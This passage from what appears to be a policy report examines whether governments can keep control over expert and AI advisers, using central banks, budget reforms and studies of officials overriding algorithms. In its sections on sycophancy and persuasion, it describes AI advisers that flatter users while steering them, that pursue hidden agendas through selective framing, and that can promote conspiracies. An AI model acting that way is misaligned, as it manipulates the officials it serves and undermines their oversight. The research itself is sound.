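The cost is the sum of the squared misses on inflation and output, using the government's own weights, and leaves out an amount that is the same in every row. The government does best by its own standards when it appoints a banker who disagrees with it. The banker lets a recession run deeper than the government would like, and in return nobody expects high inflation. This works only if the government can't take the decision back whenever it dislikes the result. Similarly, Fershtman and Judd's company owners gained from a manager with different goals only if they left him alone.

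Susanne Lohmann, in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), showed that the government can do better still if it keeps the power to overrule the banker but would suffer a substantial loss by using it. In ordinary times the loss outweighs the benefit of overruling her. In an extreme crisis the government would overrule her, and since the banker knows this, she gives way just enough to prevent it. The government therefore never has to use the power, but the power still affects policy. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Treasury a similar power to give the Bank orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", which the Treasury did not use in the first quarter-century. An AI adviser that is never overruled could be under the same sort of control, if its developers had built it to anticipate what ministers would refuse to accept.

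The evidence broadly supports the theory. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. But countries whose voters hate inflation may be more likely both to create an independent bank and to keep prices stable, so independence may explain only part of the lower inflation.

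### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) lists the main rules that protect the Federal Reserve, or Fed, from politicians. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president can normally expect to fill two of the seven seats in a four-year term. The president may remove a governor only "for cause". The Fed sets its own budget. Representatives of the regional reserve banks, which private banks own, vote on interest rates alongside the governors.

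In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors. He cited allegations, which she denies, that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Lower courts let Cook stay while she sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld those rulings by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress may protect governors from dismissal, that courts can review a president's reasons, and that a governor must hear the charges and have a chance to answer them before being removed. The Court did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook. It said only that the bar is "substantial" and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

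The same day, the Court ruled in another case that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the Fed is the only exception so far. Kathryn Judge, a law professor quoted in Commercial Record's *What the Supreme Court's Ruling Means for Federal Reserve Independence* (2026), thinks the Fed's independence is "not as robust as it was" because the general principle of non-political judgement has weakened.

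In October Trump started again, appointing three members of his administration to investigate Cook and advise him whether there was cause to remove her. They will hold a closed hearing on 14 December (Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). Her lawyer says she has "no legal obligation" to attend and won't unless the White House changes the arrangements (CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Her original lawsuit is back with a district judge, who had asked both sides to propose by 6 November how it should proceed (The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*).

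Meanwhile the Fed has done the opposite of what Trump wants. In September, under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump chose, it raised interest rates for the first time in three years, and investors expect another rise next week. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reports that the previous chair, Jerome Powell, has stayed on as a governor, which prevents Trump from filling his seat. Trump's pressure may be working in less visible ways. Warsh and Trump have spoken several times since May, and earlier calls that Trump revealed do not appear in the chair's published calendar, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026).

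The Fed's independence has held, although one more vote on the Court would have let Trump remove Cook while her case continued. Even when a president can't get lower interest rates, the elected government as a whole keeps the final say, because Congress could abolish the governors' protection from removal with an ordinary law.

American politicians have ended this kind of delegation before. They let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, then created a second bank five years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and easily won re-election. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the Court's opinion, blames Jackson's campaign against the bank for much of the series of financial panics between 1837 and 1907. But he was defending the Fed's independence, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in her dissent that the question deserved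 more than a few paragraphs of history. If Roberts is right, voters endorsed a decision to remove the experts that harmed later generations.

### A budget system that departments dropped

The US government has also tried to put expert analysis into the budget. In 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought in economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had worked mainly for the air force. They built the planning, programming and budgeting system. A traditional budget lists what each office buys, such as salaries and fuel. The new system grouped spending by purpose, such as deterring a nuclear attack, projected costs several years ahead and compared ways of achieving the same purpose. It could help McNamara judge whether submarines or bombers would deter an attack more cheaply, and he used the analysis to overrule generals.

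In 1965 President Johnson ordered most civilian departments to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. In 1971 the Nixon administration told them they no longer had to submit the documents the system required. The political scientist Allen Schick concluded in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the analysis had never become part of how departments put their budgets together. Analysts wrote studies, while the budget staff kept preparing figures in the old format, which Congress also used when it voted the money. Another political scientist, Aaron Wildavsky, had argued in 1969 that nobody knew how to do what the system demanded.

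Departments could easily abandon the system because they had never stopped working in the old way. An AI adviser that drafts the figures would be part of the routine from the start, so it would avoid the weakness Schick identified. But departments might then stop preparing budgets the old way, which would make the adviser much harder to drop.

The Pentagon kept a version of the system, perhaps partly because of Cold War rivalry. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon's analysts worked for a minister who used their results, and that weapons take years to buy, which suits long-range planning. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the system, partly because it was too slow for competition with China.

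### The British budget without a forecast

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own borrowing rules. It cannot block a budget. In September 2022 a new prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, took office promising to challenge economic orthodoxy. Kwarteng dismissed the Treasury's most senior official and declined the OBR's offer of a forecast. On 23 September, in what became known as the "mini-budget", he announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast.

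The pound fell to its lowest level ever against the dollar, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within a week. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to keep the market working. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor reversed nearly all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

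It is hard to tell how much of this was a penalty for going without the experts. Lenders would probably have disliked £45 billion of tax cuts even with a forecast attached. Interest rates were rising around the world, and many British pension funds had borrowed in a way that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. But lenders normally use the OBR's forecast to judge whether the government's plans add up, and ministers soon acted as though its absence mattered, promising a forecast for 23 November and then, as the trouble continued, bringing the date forward to 31 October. A 2024 law lets the OBR assess very large tax and spending measures on its own initiative if the Treasury doesn't ask it to.

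Ignoring an adviser with no legal power can therefore be very costly, even when no rival state is involved. If lenders came to trust an AI adviser's forecasts, a finance minister who published a budget against its advice might face the same reaction. This pressure would mostly apply to large totals. Lenders reacted to tax cuts of £45 billion, but they would hardly notice if a minister moved £40 million from roads to hospitals. So the minister might often overrule the adviser on small items but almost never on the size of the deficit.

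The United States can ignore its forecasters with less risk than Britain because it borrows in a currency that the rest of the world wants to hold. In 2025 Congress passed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The White House rejected the estimate, and no crisis like Britain's followed.

### Getting out of the arrangement

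Most of these arrangements were easy to leave because each had a narrow job. A general AI adviser might forecast tax revenue, compare hospital budgets and draft the minister's letters, so a ministry that stopped trusting its budget advice might have to give up its other work too. Governments could buy separate systems for separate tasks, each with its own limits, but they would lose some of the benefit of one system that can relate the tax forecast to the hospitals' requests.

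Each arrangement also rested on a law or a formal order, so opponents knew what they had to repeal and whom to lobby. When an AI adviser gains influence by habit, there is no such law to repeal. Cancelling the contract might be simpler than repealing an Act, but somebody would first have to notice that the adviser was settling decisions. A parliament could solve this fairly easily by authorising the adviser for a few years at a time, as Congress did with the closure commissions. The adviser's role would then end unless a majority voted to keep it.

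A government can replace its human experts, though slowly. Trump has tried for more than a year to remove one Fed governor without success, but he has already chosen the Fed's chair, and other seats will open as terms end. A government could replace an AI model much faster, but only if another supplier offered one that was about as good, and few companies can. It would also need people to do the work while it changed systems, and they may have lost the skill. The Fed's rate-setters also vote separately and the public learns who disagreed, whereas identical copies of one model would provide no such record of dissent.

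Governments in these cases could also turn to other experts. The 2005 closure commission examined the Pentagon's forecast that the round would save $49 billion over 20 years and called it "vastly overestimated". In 2022 the International Monetary Fund criticised the British tax cuts within days, without waiting for the OBR. A government advised by an AI system could do the same only if auditors, opposition parties and lenders kept staff or AI systems that did not make the same mistakes as the adviser.

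## Experiments and surveys: how officials and citizens respond to machine advice

Experiments can show whether officials would treat the same advice differently if a machine gave it, which past dealings with human experts can't. Researchers can give two groups identical advice, tell one group that it came from a computer, and compare what the groups do.

### A low score and a good report

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Participants saw a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants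 had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

The scores always conflicted with the written assessments, because the lowest-scoring teacher had a good or mixed assessment and a higher-scoring teacher had the bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, would have led participants to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often when the score came from an algorithm.

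| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough to be due to chance, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. About nine in ten participants overrode the score, whether it came from the algorithm or a consultant. The citizens were reasonable stand-ins for decision-makers, since Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

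This is encouraging for human oversight, but the participants may have been rejecting good advice. A few lines from a personnel officer rarely justify overruling a score that is right 95 per cent of the time. Perhaps the participants didn't believe the figure, since they had never seen the algorithm work. Psychologists have often found automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who use reliable machines every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials could become just as deferential after repeatedly using a system that performs well.

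In the experiment with 904 citizens, the researchers also gave the low-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in half the cases. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3 per cent of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The evidence for this gap is borderline. The gap was no larger when the score came from an algorithm, so the algorithm's apparent neutrality did not remove the prejudice or clearly make it worse.

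If officials behave this way with an AI adviser, they will examine the recommendations that surprise them and approve the ones that fit what they already believe. The override rate could then look healthy even though officials were approving errors that matched their beliefs. A finance minister who thinks her health department is wasteful might check every increase the adviser proposed for its budget and none of the cuts.

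### After the childcare benefits scandal

The survey of civil servants went out in February 2021, after a scandal over childcare benefits had become public. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to select applications for closer checks. Staff then reviewed those applications by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that their investigations were discriminatory too. The tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

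The civil servants were about half as likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm as when it came from consultants. They also dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often than the one with the Dutch name (5.0 per cent against 8.3 per cent), the reverse of the pattern among citizens. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most likely reason. A third of the participants named it when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 participants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates, 6.9 and 8.8 per cent.

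Another possibility is that civil servants answering a government-run panel wanted to appear unprejudiced. That could explain how they treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but it is a less plausible explanation for their distrust of the algorithm.

If the scandal was the cause, one public failure can make officials much warier of machine advice, at least for a few weeks. But this can happen only if the failure becomes public. The benefits algorithm harmed identifiable families who could complain, whereas an AI adviser that set road spending slightly too low every year might never cause a scandal.

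### Ceding the decision in Peru

Participants in the Dutch experiments could refuse the advice, but Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an agency that let an algorithm decide. Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against firms, all with legal deadlines. In 2023 it used an algorithm to assign each case to an analyst, based on the case's complexity, its deadline and the time each stage usually takes. The algorithm's assignments were final for 56 randomly selected analysts, while managers assigned cases to the other 39. The trial covered 1,405 real cases.

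By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44 per cent of the cases managers assigned and 38 per cent of those the algorithm assigned. After allowing for differences between analysts and between cases, the gap was about 5 percentage points, or roughly 40 cases. A gap this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if the algorithm made no difference, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers found no sign in fines or appeals that the work on either group of cases was worse.

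The managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. They gave more of the complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm barely did this, and complex cases accounted for most of its disadvantage. The agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts, and its data didn't record who wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure.

The researchers also displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish these cases on time. Nearly all the gain was in cases that managers had assigned, though the difference between those and other cases could be due to chance.

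The models of competition assume that a state gains speed or quality by ceding decisions to machines. In Peru, ceding a decision to software made the agency slower, while using the same software as an aid made it slightly faster. A government in that position would face no competitive pressure to cede the decision. But the software was a scheduling program with few inputs. A current AI system could read everything an analyst had written and might judge her strengths better than a busy manager. The trial may also overstate how well managers usually do, because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about. No group of managers received the algorithm's list with the power to change it, so the trial can't show whether they would have used that power well.

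### Language models as assistants to officials

Trials that gave officials a language model have had better results. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps caseworkers in the United States work out which public benefits their clients can get. In a randomised trial, it improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, and by more in the hardest cases. Another trial involved 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts, about half of the country's trial judges. Only about a quarter of them had used a language model before. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the system returned at least $38 for every dollar spent on it.

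Better accuracy and faster courts are good reasons for governments to adopt these tools. But neither result shows whether officials weighed the model's answers or copied them, and a caseworker who copied a good chatbot would also become more accurate.

In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, even though it made them more accurate. An office may drop useful advice because using it never became part of the routine, as with the American cities that tested better letters and never sent them. A tool built into a form caseworkers have to fill in would be harder to neglect.

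Senior officials are consulting AI more often. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. In the survey, 27 per cent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. The question doesn't distinguish a senator who asks a chatbot for background from one who adopts its conclusion.

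One worry is that the model will tell officials what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this with 30 tasks, including dividing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding whether to support a public policy. The model's advice was more agreeable than disagreeable in every task, and more flattering than critical. Yet it pulled people's decisions closer together, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them further in the direction they already leaned.

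An adviser's flattery may therefore hide its influence. A minister could feel that the AI system agreed with her while it moved her towards the position it recommends to everyone. If several ministries or governments relied on the same model, their policies might grow more alike without anyone deciding they should.

### How well AI persuades

An AI adviser that is good at changing minds can influence a minister even if it has no power to decide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and several groups of people could persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the issues,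 did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

AI moved people about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters, 7 for professional canvassers and 5 for ordinary members of the public. Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved only to about 10 points. None of the 275 people tested beat the AI's average.

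The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters typically wrote 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

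The AI also changed what people did with their own money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

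A chatbot's influence also depends on whether people are willing to discuss the subject with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

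Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar point about politics in general. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, so Tadepalli expects its effects to be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. This is some evidence against such effects, though a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election.

### An adviser with an agenda

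A minister, unlike a voter, has asked for the advice, reads it as part of her job, and deals with the subject every day. Eight weeks may contain very little persuasion for someone who seldom discusses economic policy with a chatbot. A finance minister might discuss it with her AI adviser for an hour a day. The fading of the effect also protects her less, because she may sign the budget the same week, and the adviser can repeat its case next year.

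In other respects she is harder to persuade than the people in these studies, most of whom were online volunteers with no responsibility for the policy. She has probably heard the main arguments before, her party and coalition partners have their own views, and her officials can tell her what the adviser has left out.

An adviser's influence on a minister also depends on whether she knows it has an aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues. Disclosing that a chatbot was trying to persuade reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label did little. A biased briefing would carry no such disclosure, and a minister could give it her full attention, as she would an open argument, while taking it for neutral analysis. Kalla and colleagues tested chatbots that had people's full attention or hid their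 aim, but not both, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

An agenda might come from the supplier, from whoever writes the system's instructions, or from an unnoticed flaw in training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power even if every side had equal access to AI, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. If the finance ministry and the opposition both used AI advisers from the same company, neither might ever hear an argument for a position the company had ruled out.

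In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. But instructing the models to use only accurate information made their misleading arguments far less effective, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

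An accuracy rule wouldn't stop an adviser from choosing which true facts to mention. For example, the adviser could describe the hospital programme by its waiting lists and the road programme by its overspending. A ministry could reduce this risk by asking for the strongest case on each side and keeping briefings short. But shorter briefings would make the system somewhat less useful, since the facts that persuade officials can also inform them.

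### What citizens say about AI in government

Voters could punish a government for relying too much on AI, or for refusing to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the source of the "failure by success" idea discussed earlier, includes an experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,198 people in the UK to read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some read about human officials doing the work, some about AI doing it with clear benefits, and some about AI with those benefits and one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people couldn't challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

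Reading about the benefits of AI, rather than about human officials, raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised their feeling of losing control by 0.36 points. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so part of the rise in trust may only reflect having read that AI was quick. When people also read about dependence on AI, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to 5.43.

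*Artificial Intelligence in Government* interprets this as a warning that support could collapse as people learn more about the risks. That is plausible, but participants read about each risk in a paragraph written to highlight it, and nobody read a matching paragraph about the faults of human officials. People who had just read about a biased judge or a lost benefits claim might have answered differently.

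Other surveys have asked related questions. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 Dutch citizens. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a newsletter from caucusai and a weaker source, includes a poll of American voters. Answers vary widely with the question and with what people have just read.

| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
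|---|---|---|
| UK adults who had read about human officials | Should the state use more or less AI? | 45% more |
| UK adults who had read about AI's benefits | The same | 23% more |
| UK adults who had also read about a risk | The same | 66–71% less |
| Dutch citizens | How likely are you to ask AI about candidates, parties or election issues? | 10% likely, 77% unlikely |
| American voters | Is political information from candidates or from AI more trustworthy? | 36% candidates, 14% AI |

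The fall from 45 to 23 per cent is less alarming than it looks. People who had just read that AI was already doing the work may have felt that the state was using enough of it. The 45 per cent may also be an error, because the paper gives exactly the same figure, 45.4, for the share of people who felt a lack of control.

None of these questions was about whether a government should let AI settle its decisions. The Dutch question was about people's own votes, and asking a machine how to vote may feel like giving up something personal. The American one compared AI with politicians, whom many voters distrust. A person could refuse to ask a chatbot how to vote and still want the finance minister to consult one. Carl Shulman's prediction that voters will punish politicians for ignoring good AI advice also remains untested, because these surveys were about AI in general rather than an adviser with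 a public record of being right.

### Stakes, habit, rivals and leaders

The Dutch participants lost nothing if they dismissed the wrong teacher. An official who overrules an algorithm at work may have to explain herself if things go wrong, which could make her more deferential. But she may also take more care because a real person's job is at stake. Peru's agency worked on real cases, but its analysts couldn't refuse the lists they received. Agencies that already use algorithms to advise staff can provide better evidence, because their records show what officials did in real cases.

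Few experiments last long enough for habits to form. Those that ran for 8 and 14 weeks are long for this research, but a ministry might use the same adviser for ten years. A longer trial is planned in Sri Lanka, where researchers will give economic policymakers an AI tool that finds relevant research. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use in Sri Lanka's Economic Policymaking*, gives an end date of January 2028. The main outcomes are the policymakers' self-reported attitudes and practices, and a later update (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) added how much they use the tool. These measures should show whether policymakers come to rely on the tool, but not whether their decisions improve.

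No participant in these studies had a rival who gained by delegating more. Researchers could add rivals to the Dutch experiment by ranking each school board against boards that always followed the score, and rewarding those that ranked highest. If the score really were 95 per cent accurate, the boards that overrode it would soon see that they were falling behind. Many might then stop overriding it, though some would probably accept a lower rank to keep a teacher they believed in.

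Researchers have also tested few of the people who make the largest decisions. Elected politicians sometimes take part in experiments. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes one on policy evidence, without AI, that recruited 232 American mayors, councillors and other local officials by email. Prime ministers and finance ministers are too few and too busy for a trial of this kind. They also rarely get advice in the way these experiments present it. A junior official may put the question to the AI system and a senior one may shorten the answer. Even a minister determined to question machine advice may then read half a page without knowing which sentences, if any, a machine wrote.

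## Algorithms already in use: how often officials overrule them

Most of the advisory software that public agencies already use is simple. An official enters facts about a person, the software adds up points and displays a score or category, and the official decides what to do. These tools are much weaker than a modern AI adviser, and they advise clerks, police officers and judges, not ministers. But governments promise the same arrangement for AI, in which the system advises and an official decides.

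### The rates

From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Caseworkers could change the result. In its article *Poland*, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, gives an early figure showing that they did so in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research put the rate higher, but still below 4 per cent.

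Spain's police use a system called VioGén, which estimates a woman's risk of further attacks from her answers about domestic violence. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave 95 per cent of scores unchanged. This often-quoted figure is weak evidence. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the police data and took the number from a 2014 study. It also describes the number once as a share of scores and once as a share of officers, which could be very different. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, still gives it as the normal rate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* mentions only a power to raise the score, so the figure may miss cases where an officer thought it too high.

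In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to judge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's assessment about 3 per cent of the time.

Two studies have better data because they use case records. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) covers caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service, who decide whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a support programme.

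| Who decides | Period | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre staff | Early figures, after 2014 | Just under 1% | AlgorithmWatch |
| Catalan prison staff | Reported in 2021 | About 3% | La Vanguardia |
| Spanish police | 2014 study | 5% | Eticas |
| Swedish caseworkers | 2022 | 13.5% | Rambjer |
| American bail judges | 2016 to early 2020 | 18% | Angelova and colleagues |

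The averages combine very different rates for different kinds of recommendation. The American judges overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant but more than half of those to detain one. The Swedish caseworkers departed from 9 per cent of recommendations to let someone search alone and 54 per cent of those to put someone in a programme. The 54 per cent may be too high, because the data don't record each decision directly. Rambjer sometimes had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months, and some people may have been waiting for a place.

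Officials can also overrule a tool without recording that they did so. Some Polish caseworkers changed the answers they entered until the software put the person in the group they wanted, and the statistics would count those cases as agreement.

### The least-refused tool had the weakest basis

The Polish case suggests that officials can accept bad tools as readily as good ones. Staff almost never overruled the software, although nobody had established its accuracy. It scored people's answers to 24 questions, and a hidden formula converted the scores into one of three groups. The labour ministry never estimated anybody's chances of finding a job. It tried out versions of the formula on pilot data until about 60 per cent of people fell into the middle group, which got most of the help, and 20 per cent into each of the others.

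After the law passed, the ministry adjusted the formula again, this time aiming for 70 per cent in the middle group. It expected the change to affect more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. That is probably more people than caseworkers affected by changing individual results. The history of the formula shows more than the override rate does about who decided what help unemployed Poles got.

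Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that the tool shut many people out of support programmes and left them without a right of appeal. For someone put in the wrong group, the simplest remedy was a caseworker willing to change the result.

### When officials refuse, are they right?

The most careful evidence comes from the bail study. Each judge receives a report with a recommendation and scores from 1 to 6 for the defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. The law allows judges to consider only those risks, so researchers can measure how well the judges decide.

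A judge who releases fewer defendants will usually see less misconduct, even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could estimate this by comparing outcomes across judges, because the court assigns cases more or less at random and some judges release nearly everyone.

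The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The good judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the tool ignored. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

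Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the override rate does not measure the quality of a judge's overrides. Suppose a tool chooses between two options in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100, and officials override it in 50 cases, a rate of 5 per cent. If every override is right, 50 errors remain. If officials override at random, they correct about 5 errors and introduce about 45, leaving about 140.

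Rambjer used a similar method on 130,705 Swedish decisions by 892 caseworkers. The Swedish tool was poor. It classified people correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for guessing, and the agency replaced it with a new version in 2023. Even so, only 20 per cent of the caseworkers did better than the tool at identifying the people who would find full-time work without help. A caseworker who overrode the tool at the average rate lowered jobseekers' chance of having a full-time job within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who always followed it. After a year, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

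Managers can make a tool worse too. The agency set cut-offs that favoured people who had been unemployed for longer, rather than using the tool's scores as they stood. Only about 5 per cent of the caseworkers beat the tool's original ranking. By Rambjer's measure, the cut-offs did nearly as much damage as the caseworkers' overrides, although helping the long-term unemployed first was a political choice that the measure doesn't capture.

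Some of the caseworkers' refusals may also have been choices between the service's goals of helping the people most at risk and raising overall employment, which can conflict. When caseworkers overrode the tool because they thought someone would soon find work, those people did find work more often than the average jobseeker, so the caseworkers were not simply bad at predicting. Other overrides had different reasons, such as a jobseeker not wanting to join a programme. The tool also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted. Caseworkers offset this by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, and employment among the Swedish-born fell.

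Restaurant inspectors in one trial did little good by overruling algorithms. In the preliminary paper *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues studied a city department that gave inspectors lists of restaurants to visit. The restaurants that the algorithms picked had over 50 per cent more violations than those the inspectors chose. Yet the inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had picked as one they had ranked highly themselves. The researchers found little sign that the inspectors had good reasons for this, such as shorter journeys or more serious hazards. Distrust of machines is an unlikely explanation, because the department had not told the inspectors that algorithms were involved.

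### Where refusing helped

A fault in a child-protection tool provides the best evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the tool in 2016. When someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be at risk, the tool uses government records to score the case from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The county later found that the software had been reading some records wrongly, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

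Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. The workers took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they sent investigators to 65 per cent of the cases it would have put in the highest-risk category, and afterwards to 77 per cent. But they were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. In particular, they tended to investigate when the displayed score made a dangerous case look safe.

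The workers could do this because they had listened to the call and could look up the family's records themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the fault affected some kinds of cases more than others, and workers may have been reacting to those differences. Most of the errors were also small. Still, nobody had warned the workers about the fault, and they made up for part of it during ordinary work.

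*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more strictly than the algorithm recommended. The officers may have known which parolees were dangerous, or stricter supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone, in which case choosing people by lottery would have worked too. The bail study avoids this problem by holding the number of people released constant.

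Officials seem to do well when they have relevant information that the tool lacks, as the managers in Peru did. That advantage may shrink, since a current AI system could read the whole case file and a transcript of the call. A finance minister advised by such a system would still have some information it lacked, such as what her coalition partners had told her in private, but her officials would have less such information.

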